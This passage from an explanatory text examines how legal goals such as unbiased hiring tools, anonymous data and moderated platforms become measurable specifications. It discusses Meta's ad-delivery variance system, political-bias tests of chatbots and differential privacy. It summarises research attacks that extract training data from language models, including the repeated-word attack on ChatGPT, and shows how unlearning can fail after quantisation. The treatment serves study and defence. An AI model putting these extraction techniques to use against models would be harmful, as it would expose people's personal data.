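Missing data were a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 80 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of the most selected group. The first group's impact ratio is 0.8. If another 100 applicants did not state their race and all of them belong to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 80/300 to 180/300, depending on how many of them were selected, and its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

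On this assumption, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They called the lack of reports from the rest "null compliance" because it proves neither compliance nor violation. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

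Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. About half of all audits could still include a low ratio, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios. The published ratios are also poor evidence about hiring tools in general. An employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones would be.

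City officials did little to test employers' decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When they placed test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

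An employer that wants to know whether its tool is biased therefore needs a stricter specification than the law's. The specification would require using data from the employer's own applicants and its actual cut-off score, and reporting the range of results that missing data allow. It would also need a threshold and a rule for what happens when the tool doesn't meet it.

### Meta: a threshold agreed with the government

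Meta had to meet a threshold. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused the company of violating the Fair Housing Act, partly because its algorithms considered sex and race when choosing which users saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, according to the department's page on the case. It also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

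The system compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with heavier users counting for more. The actual audience is the people who were shown this ad. Variance is the earth mover's distance between the two, meaning the smallest share of impressions (showings of the ad) that would have to move from one group to another to make the distributions match. Meta calculates it by adding up the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences and halving the total.

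Suppose the eligible audience is 55% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, while the ad's impressions are split 65%, 14%, 13% and 8%. The differences are 10, 6, 2 and 2 points, so the variance is 10%. Variance is a selection-rate measure, which suits housing ads because nobody has to qualify to see one. It does not detect bias in the advertiser's targeting, since targeting determines who is eligible. The settlement dealt with targeting separately, by barring options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics.

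Coverage is the percentage of ads whose variance is at or below a limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023. The table shows the final targets and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as independent reviewer, and the department accepted.

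| Variance limit | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 91.7% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 5% by sex | 84.5% | 89.0% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 10% by estimated race | 81.0% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 5% by estimated race | 61.0% | 68.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta passed every test, but the targets allowed some violations to remain. Up to 19% of the larger ads could exceed 10% variance by race. The enforcing department had agreed to these numbers, and the judge adopted them as an order. The FDA, by contrast, acted alone when it wrote a tolerance into the Delaney Clause, and it lost in court.

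Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each ad, but could not see data on individual users. To examine the earlier steps, it invented ten million users and 10,000 ads and had Meta process them. It made observations on three sources of error:

- **Sampling.** Meta estimates each eligible audience from about 6,000 users, and Guidehouse found that its selection was consistent with random sampling. Some samples were much smaller. The reviewer treated anything above 385 users as adequate, because that gives a margin of error of five percentage points, but such a margin is as wide as the stricter variance limit. The weakness had little effect on the result because more than 99% of ads had larger samples every day.
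- **Privacy noise.** Meta adds random noise to its counts by race, a technique called differential privacy. Over 30 runs on the same invented data, one ad's variance came out anywhere from 3.12% to 14.07%, so it could pass the stricter limit or fail the looser one by luck. Across all ads the errors mostly cancelled out, and average coverage rose by less than 0.6 points.
- **Inferred race.** Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates it from surname and area, and assigns a user to a group when the probability exceeds 50%. When Guidehouse used 60% instead and left out the noise, coverage at the 10% limit rose by 1.9 points and coverage at the 5% limit fell by about as much. Shifts of that size would not have cost Meta a pass, but they could for a company that beat its target by one point.

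Guidehouse concluded that none of this changed the verdict, but its job was only to check the agreed metric. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether that metric was the right one and found three gaps.

The first gap is that variance is calculated from impressions, not people. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions are balanced. The second is that coverage gives every ad equal weight, however many impressions it receives. The race target allows a company to leave out 19% of ads. Using some 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all impressions. They presented this as a possibility, not as something Meta had done. The third is that a platform can reduce variance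 by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

The researchers also tested the system by buying 36 pairs of ads. The ads in each pair were identical except that one was declared a housing ad, which switches the system on. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads that the system had already adjusted, which makes these figures somewhat circular. But delivery clearly shifted. In one test, the share of impressions going to Black users fell from 60–65% to 43–44%.

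Despite the improvement, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Imana and colleagues got better results on both measures by splitting the budget equally among demographic groups and running a separate campaign for each. The loss of reach therefore resulted from Meta's design, and a target for the number of people reached might have prevented it.

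The design also involves choosing whether "no bias" means that a system ignores sex and race or that its results do not differ by sex or race. Meta's system does not use a person's race directly when it adjusts a bid, but it responds to the measured racial balance of the ad's audience. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system succeeds, the outcome is the same as if it had used race directly. A lawyer who reads the mandate as a ban on considering race could object to this method, while another lawyer sees it as compliance.

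The coverage targets and outside reviews were due to end with the settlement's term on 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, so those ads give some idea of how it performs without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues declared their test ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black users and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested one ad on three audiences, so the result is suggestive at most.

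### Political neutrality as a score

Political bias has no equivalent of a selection rate. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This duty concerns intent and disclosure at least as much as the model's answers.

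In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, turned the order into contract requirements in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vendors must supply documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model was built and tested, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, including results of bias evaluations. The memo specifies no metric or passing score, so companies largely choose the measure themselves.

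*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the wording on each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, meaning they were less biased on this test.

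OpenAI also estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on the denominator, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred is political, an overall rate of 0.01% means 1% of political answers are biased.

*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for one essay favouring a Democratic policy and another favouring the Republican alternative. A grader model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

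The grader was a Claude model, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked it against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of individual judgements. Human raters agreed with one another only 85% of the time, so even people do not judge the construct consistently.

As with hiring, the ranking depends on the measure. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are nearly tied on even-handedness, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. The same model can also score differently under the two companies' methods. A model that argued passionately for whichever side the user named could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because its answers for the two sides would match, but badly on OpenAI's, which penalises amplifying the user's view.

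The journalist who asked Gemini about Modi, Trump and Zelenskyy in 2024 ran an informal paired test. In such a test, matching answers are a sign of neutrality only if the facts are also alike. If users on one side of a debate make 20 false claims in every 100 and users on the other side make 10, a model that corrects exactly the false claims will correct the first side twice as often, which is truthful but looks uneven. To correct both sides equally often, the model would have to let some false claims pass or dispute some true ones. Because the base rates differ, as they do in the hiring example, a vendor that promises both truth and neutrality has to say which kind of equality it means.

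## Choosing measures for "no personal data"

A team that must show "no bias" has to choose between conflicting measures. For "no personal data", the main privacy laws accept some remaining risk, but they describe the acceptable amount in words such as "very small" and "insignificant". The team has to turn those words into a number and decide who must be protected, and from whom.

### Legal tests that accept some risk

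The American health privacy rule, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, stops restricting patient data once the data no longer identify anyone. A hospital or insurer can meet this standard in two ways. Under the first, called safe harbour, it removes 18 types of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Under the second, an expert determines and documents that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small".

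*Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of re-identification. It sets no numerical level for a "very small" risk, because the risk depends on what other data the recipient can get. For instance, voter registers can link names to birth dates and ZIP codes. They were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient table could be riskier in North Carolina.

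The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Data count as anonymous if nobody could identify the people in them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interpreted this phrase in its July 2026 draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant in reality" but does not have to be zero. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, so the details may change.

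The European test is harder to pass in two ways. The American expert considers an expected recipient, whereas the EDPB's list of people who might need to be considered includes rogue employees, investigative journalists and cybercriminals. The risk must also be insignificant for everyone in the dataset, so a low average is not enough.

An engineer who specifies only the contents of a shared file can miss risks elsewhere, as one of the EDPB's examples shows. A media company wants to give a public authority data that only the company's own records could link to people. The authority obeys the law and won't break into the company's servers, so the data are anonymous for the authority. But the servers are poorly protected, hackers have broken into them before, and the same hackers might intercept the shared data. The data are not anonymous for those hackers, so the company decides to upgrade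 its network security and test again.

The EU's highest court confirmed in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not tell who had written them without further information. Some of the writers complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. According to *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The agency still lost on the duty to inform, because that duty depends on whether the agency could identify people when it collected the comments. A specification for "no personal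 data" therefore needs to name both the holder and the duty.

The European Commission proposed changing the definition in November 2025. Under its text, data that someone could use to identify a person would not necessarily be personal. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as the IAPP reported. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the current definition. Parliament had yet to settle its own position, so for now the existing test is the one to build to.

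The EDPB adapts the test to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), reasoning that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. A model that fails the test can still be legal, but its developer must comply with the GDPR for the model as well as for the training data.

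### How "very small" became 0.09

The oldest common metric for re-identification is k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in a 2002 paper. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears at least k times. Quasi-identifiers are details that do not name anyone but that an outsider might already know. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out more than half of Americans, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. The table shows six invented patients before and after a hospital makes their records 3-anonymous.

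| Original record | Released record | Diagnosis (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 31, postcode 1011 | Woman, 30–39, area 101 | Asthma |
| Woman, 34, postcode 1015 | Woman, 30–39, area 101 | Diabetes |
| Woman, 38, postcode 1019 | Woman, 30–39, area 101 | Migraine |
| Man, 52, postcode 2040 | Man, 50–59, area 204 | HIV |
| Man, 55, postcode 2043 | Man, 50–59, area 204 | HIV |
| Man, 59, postcode 2047 | Man, 50–59, area 204 | HIV |

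A neighbour who knows that the 34-year-old woman is in the data has a one-in-three chance of picking her record. In general, the chance is at most 1/k. But a neighbour of the 55-year-old man learns that he has HIV without knowing which record is his. Researchers later added requirements that diagnoses vary within each group. The EDPB's draft also has separate tests for inference and for the isolation of records.

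The European Medicines Agency, which publishes the clinical trial reports that drug companies submit, recommended in its 2016 guidance that a patient's chance of re-identification be no higher than 0.09. Health Canada adopted the same limit when it began publishing trial reports in 2019. The limit corresponds to a minimum group size of 11, because 1/11 is 0.0909. A strict reading would require at least 12.

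The limit applies to the probability that someone tries to identify a patient multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. For a report on a public website, the first probability is usually set to 1, on the assumption that someone will try. For data behind a login, a company might set it to 0.1, and then even groups of two would pass, since 0.1 × 0.5 is 0.05. The first probability is usually a judgement, and the EDPB warns against relying on a "lack of motivation", which is hard to prove and can change.

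The main justification for 0.09 is precedent. The agency that runs Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has long barred researchers from publishing counts of one to ten patients. The smallest group they can report is therefore 11, which gives a limit of 1/11, or about 0.09. Other data holders use minimum groups of 3, 5 or 20, which would give limits of 0.33, 0.2 and 0.05. The EMA chose a value from the cautious end of this range. None of these limits was calculated from how much harm a re-identified patient suffers or how many such patients society should accept.

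A risk of 0.09 is high by the standards of other fields. It is 90,000 times the one-in-a-million cancer risk that the FDA once called trivial, although the two aren't directly comparable, because 0.09 is the risk when an attacker is already at work. If 1,100 patients are all in groups of 11, an attacker who makes a guess about each patient will get about 100 right, but won't know which guesses were correct.

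There is some evidence that the limit works better than this suggests. In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson et al., 2020), a team tried to identify 500 American patients from a report on a prescription eye drop. A company had anonymised the report under the two agencies' rules. The team found six suspected matches, all with low confidence, and each took about 24 hours' work. One of the researchers, Khaled El Emam, had helped develop this way of measuring risk. A common eye complaint is also an easy case for anonymisation. Patients with a rare disease are more recognisable, and their relatives may write about them online.

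A limit that a regulator accepts in one setting may also fail in another. In May 2026 Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, commented on the Commission's plan for anonymising search data that Google must share with rival search engines, and warned that the measures might not be "easily transferrable or sufficient" elsewhere. A company that copies 0.09 from clinical trials into, say, a location-tracking product has no precedent for using that number there.

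### Differential privacy and what epsilon means

With k-anonymity, somebody has to guess which details an attacker knows. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids the guess. It is a property of the procedure that produces a result, and it limits how much one person's data can change what comes out. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

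Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. For a simple count, such as the number of patients with HIV, the procedure can add random noise whose average size is 1/ε. With an ε of 1, the published count is typically off by one. With 0.1 it is off by ten, and with 10 it is off by a tenth, which rounding would usually remove. Budgets add up, so two releases with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. Most large systems also allow a small probability, delta, that the guarantee does not hold.

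Epsilon is easiest to interpret as a limit on changes in odds. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the result multiplies the odds of a suspicion by the ratio of the two probabilities above, and that ratio is never more than e^ε. Suppose the attacker starts out 1% sure that a certain man is in the dataset, or odds of 1 to 99. With an epsilon of 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or about 2.7%. With an epsilon of 10, they can rise to 22,026 to 99, or just over 99.5%. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it does not stop anyone from learning general facts. If a study shows that smokers get cancer more often, people will draw conclusions about a smoker who wasn't in it.

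For the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau used an epsilon of 19.61 for the file that states use to redraw electoral districts, with 17.14 for data about people and the rest for housing. Its early demonstration files had used 4.5. The Bureau raised the figure to 12.2 in April 2021 and to the final value in June, largely because data users complained that the noise made the data inaccurate. The need for accuracy therefore influenced the final value more than any judgement about what level of suspicion is tolerable.

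Epsilon varies widely across other deployments. Google trained a Spanish next-word model for its phone keyboard with an epsilon of 8.9, and in 2025 it released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, with an epsilon of 2. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found that Apple's system had an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each item a computer sent, but allowed a total epsilon of up to 16 per day and renewed that budget every morning. The last column of the table ignores delta and applies the odds calculation to one unit of whatever the system protects.

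| Deployment | Epsilon | What one unit is | A 1% suspicion can become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 2 | A sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) | 6.9% |
| Google keyboard, Spanish | 8.9 | Everything from one device | 98.7% |
| Apple, macOS 10.12 | 16 | One user's data for one day | Over 99.99% |
| 2020 census, data on people | 17.14 | One person's census record | Over 99.99% |

No regulator has fixed an acceptable epsilon for all uses. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva et al., 2023), a guide written largely by Google researchers, suggests that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection, that values up to 10 are reasonable for machine learning, and that anything higher needs other evidence. These tiers describe what engineers have achieved with useful models, so they have the same weakness as the 0.09 limit.

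*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), which the American standards agency NIST finalised in March 2025, instead asks buyers and auditors to look at more than epsilon. It presents the guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of protection at the top and supporting conditions below, such as correct code, data security and careful data collection. A vendor can advertise an epsilon of 1 and still expose everyone's data if the raw data sit on an unsecured server or the noise generator has a bug.

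### What one unit of protection covers

The four systems in the table protect different units, so they cannot be ranked by epsilon alone. VaultGemma has the lowest epsilon, but its unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If a person's data fill m units, the guarantee for that person can weaken to m times epsilon.

In this example, a woman is the subject of three web articles of 3,000 words each. Each article fills about four sequences, so her data take up 12 in all. The table compares three models whose developers could each advertise an epsilon of 2.

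| Unit of protection | Units that contain her data | Epsilon for her | A 1% suspicion can become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 12 | 24 | Over 99.99% |
| Document | 3 | 6 | 80% |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 6.9% |

Google acknowledges this in its announcement of VaultGemma, saying that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. That may be good protection for a private person whose phone number appeared once on a forum. It is much weaker for someone a local newspaper covered for a year, even though the law protects both.

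Because the EDPB wants the likelihood to be insignificant for each person, the natural unit for a legal specification is the person. That is feasible for a bank or a phone keyboard, where every record belongs to an account. It is nearly impossible for text from the web, because nobody has a list of which pages concern the same person, and a single page can concern hundreds of people. As a compromise, a developer could use the document as the unit, remove duplicate pages before training and cap the number of documents from any one site. It should then state that the guarantee covers documents, because a reader who sees only "differentially private with an epsilon of 2" would assume that it covers people.

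The guarantee also makes the model less capable. Google judged VaultGemma about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company that needs a current model will usually have to rely on tests instead of a formal guarantee.

### Testing whether a model is anonymous

Two kinds of test are directly relevant to the EDPB's two likelihoods. In a membership-inference test, the tester tries to tell which records were in the training data, often by checking whether the model predicts them better than similar new records. In an extraction test, the tester tries to make the model reproduce training data.

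Average accuracy is a poor metric for membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) argues that testers should instead report how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate. An attack that identifies 1% of the patients in a medical dataset with near certainty, and guesses at random on the rest, has an average accuracy of about 50.5%, which would look harmless despite the patients it exposed.

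Engineers can use the same metric to check a claimed epsilon. Leaving delta aside, an attack's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. If the attack wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, it can find at most 0.74% of members when epsilon is 2. When epsilon is 7 or more, the limit is above 100%, so no test result could exceed it. If a test finds 5% of members when the limit is 0.74%, and chance can't explain the excess, either the code or the claimed epsilon is wrong.

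Extraction produces more vivid evidence. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were, and dozens of these contained people's names or contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) also extracted training data from ChatGPT, although chatbots had seemed safer because their developers had trained them to behave as assistants instead of simply continuing a text. When asked to repeat a single word forever, the model eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 in fees, the researchers obtained more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including personal contact details.

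A team that had tested ChatGPT only with the 2021 method could have reported a reassuring result a month earlier. The EDPB, which cites both papers, warned regulators that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to "those attacks". It asks regulators to consider the number, frequency and quality of a developer's tests, and how the developer selected and filtered its training data. Regulators may also expect less testing of a model that only employees can access than of one that anyone can download.

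Extraction tests also have to cover the right people. If a model reproduces the details of one person in 100,000, random prompts will probably miss them, even though that person's data are still in the model. Testers therefore often add canaries, invented secrets such as "Anna Brandt's door code is 4471", to the training data and measure how readily the model completes them. By varying the number of repetitions, they can learn how often a real secret would have to appear before the model memorised it. Testers learn little from canaries about a person whose data take an unusual form that they did not think to imitate.

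Not every regulator accepts that such testing is legally necessary. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, since they hold only numerical relations between word fragments. On that view, the duty applies to a chatbot's outputs. Five months later, the EDPB's opinion rejected this as a general rule and required a case-by-case assessment. A developer that skipped testing because of the Hamburg view would have no results to show a regulator that followed the EDPB.

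### Deletion duties and unlearning

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A developer can delete a record from a database with one command, but the only certain way to remove its influence from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Developers have therefore turned to approximate unlearning, in which they adjust the trained model until it behaves as if the data had never been in its training set.

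Requiring a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data calls for a way to measure whether it does. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, uses 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A developer trains a model on all of them, applies an unlearning method to make it forget a few, and compares the result with a second model that never saw those few. A high score means that a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' answers. The methods that Maini and colleagues tested did badly. The comparison is sensible, but in practice a company that could afford to train the second model would use that model instead of unlearning.

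Even a method that scored well might not deliver what the person asked for, because the request was about information and the metric covers only a list of documents. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and argue that neither ensures the other. If a man has an article about his illness removed, the model may still infer the illness from his posts in a patients' forum and the charity run he organised. A filter on his name would block that answer but leave the data in the parameters, where anyone with a copy of the model could look for it.

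A deletion test's result can also stop being valid when the model is later compressed. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had supposedly forgotten certain texts. It quantised them, which means rounding their parameters to save memory, as companies routinely do before release. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. These methods change each parameter only slightly, and rounding reverses many of the changes. A team that ran its deletion test on the full model but released the rounded one would therefore meet its own specification while shipping a model that had regained most of the data.

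The right to erasure belongs to each individual, so averages hide failures here too. Hayes and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* that attacks tailored to each record exposed much more than the standard tests did, and that protection varied from one record to another.

A more defensible specification would treat unlearning as a stopgap. The developer would delete the source record at once, block the known outputs within a fixed number of days, test the version it ships, and leave the record out of the next full training run, which would have a set date. The developer could avoid much of the problem by keeping customer records out of training and letting the model look them up in a database, where they can be deleted.

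### The case for weak guarantees

By the odds calculation, an epsilon of 10 guarantees almost no protection. Many practitioners still defend such values, reasonably, because the calculation describes the worst case, in which an attacker who may know every other record in the dataset targets the most exposed person possible. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr et al., 2021) tested attackers of different strengths against the same privately trained models. An attacker who could choose the training data and watch every step of training came close to the theoretical limit, while those with more realistic access to the model fell far short of it.

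Membership inference attacks on large language models often do poorly even without a formal privacy guarantee. Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that in most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues (2025) got better results with an attack that needed far more computation because it required training many comparison models. In realistic conditions, it still ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

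High values of epsilon also protect some secrets better than others. An attacker guessing a nine-digit account number with no other information starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. With an epsilon of 10, that chance can rise to at most about one in 45,000. The same epsilon allows near certainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man was a patient at a clinic. An epsilon of 10 is therefore too high to rely on for a clinic's patient list, and a team should set epsilon by the secret it most needs to protect.

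The strongest objection to relying on weak attacks is that attacks improve after a release, which cannot be undone. The chance of re-identification usually grows as techniques advance and more data become available, and the EDPB recommends that holders of anonymised data reassess that risk periodically. Data that stop being anonymous become personal data again, and all the associated duties apply. A company can retest a model that runs on its own servers and withdraw it if a new attack works, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. A model released for download therefore needs a lower epsilon or cleaner training data from the start.

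While proofs and attacks still give different estimates of exposure, a developer can report both. A proven epsilon sets an upper limit on what anyone could learn, and the best attack so far sets a lower limit on what an attacker can already learn. If the proof allows an attacker to become 98.7% sure and the best attack gets to 3%, the true exposure lies somewhere in between. A regulator can then see how much of the claim depends on nobody having found a better attack.

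## Choosing measures for "no unlawful content" on platforms

Social networks rely on samples and counts because nobody can prove an upper limit on their unlawful posts, the way a developer can prove one on leaked information with differential privacy. They mostly count content that breaks their own terms of use, because moderators can judge that without a court.

A platform can meet all its targets without knowing how much unlawful content it carries. The reports that large platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) make this clear. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Most recorded no action taken on their own initiative against content for being illegal. X wrote that it takes no such measures "on the basis of illegality".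 Only Snapchat systematically marked which of its actions under its terms of service also involved illegal content (28.9% of them).

### What platforms measure in place of zero

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, which YouTube calls violative view rate | Share of sampled views that land on violating content | How serious the content is and how many people it harms |
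| Proactive rate | Share of removals that the platform found before anyone reported them | Everything the platform missed |
| Time to removal | Hours from a notice to the platform's action, usually as a median | Views before the notice, and the slowest cases |
| Reversal rate | Share of appeals that the platform grants | Wrong removals that nobody appealed |

Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views rather than posts and having reviewers label what people saw. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one (Facebook, 2019). The estimate includes violations that the platform never found and those it removed late. YouTube also samples views but excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The first rate it published was 0.16% to 0.18% of views (YouTube, 2021).

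In the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21%, compared with 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributed that rise to world events.

Such percentages can represent enormous numbers. *Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reported the Anti-Defamation League's 2020 estimate that daily Facebook users saw more than half a trillion hateful posts a year. Facebook had about 1.8 billion daily users at the time, so each saw less than one a day on average. But an average shows little about harm that falls on a few people. If 300 neighbours read a false accusation against a teacher, prevalence hardly changes. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure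 Content Moderation* (2019), the company's outside advisers recommended adding measures closer to crime statistics, which include the number of victims.

Measured prevalence can also change when the content does not. Several of Meta's figures rose in the third quarter of 2025, largely because new training changed how reviewers labelled the samples, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A stricter gambling policy slightly raised YouTube's rate the same year, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports, which could shift the numbers again. A team with a prevalence target should keep some old samples and relabel them whenever the rules or the reviewers change.

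The EU's reporting template requires platforms to report the median time to removal in hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) lets them leave out notices on which they decided not to act. A platform could act on 60% of notices within two hours, take a month to act on the rest and still report a median below two hours.

Reversal rates are easy to misread because few people appeal. If a platform removes 100,000 posts, receives 5,000 appeals and grants 1,500, its reversal rate is 30%, but it has reversed only 1.5% of its removals. The true error rate could be well above or below 30%, though people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case. To estimate the true rate, the platform has to recheck a random sample of all its removals.

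Meta now publishes an estimate of this kind, which it calls enforcement precision. At the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong under Meta's own rules. When Meta introduced the figure in 2025, it also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures measure wrongful removals, but the second is a share of all content rather than of removals. Since people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

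### The dispute over Facebook's proactive rate

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal documents to American regulators and the press. Facebook was then reporting a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes one of the documents, in which employees estimated that the company was deleting "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook", and perhaps closer to 3%.

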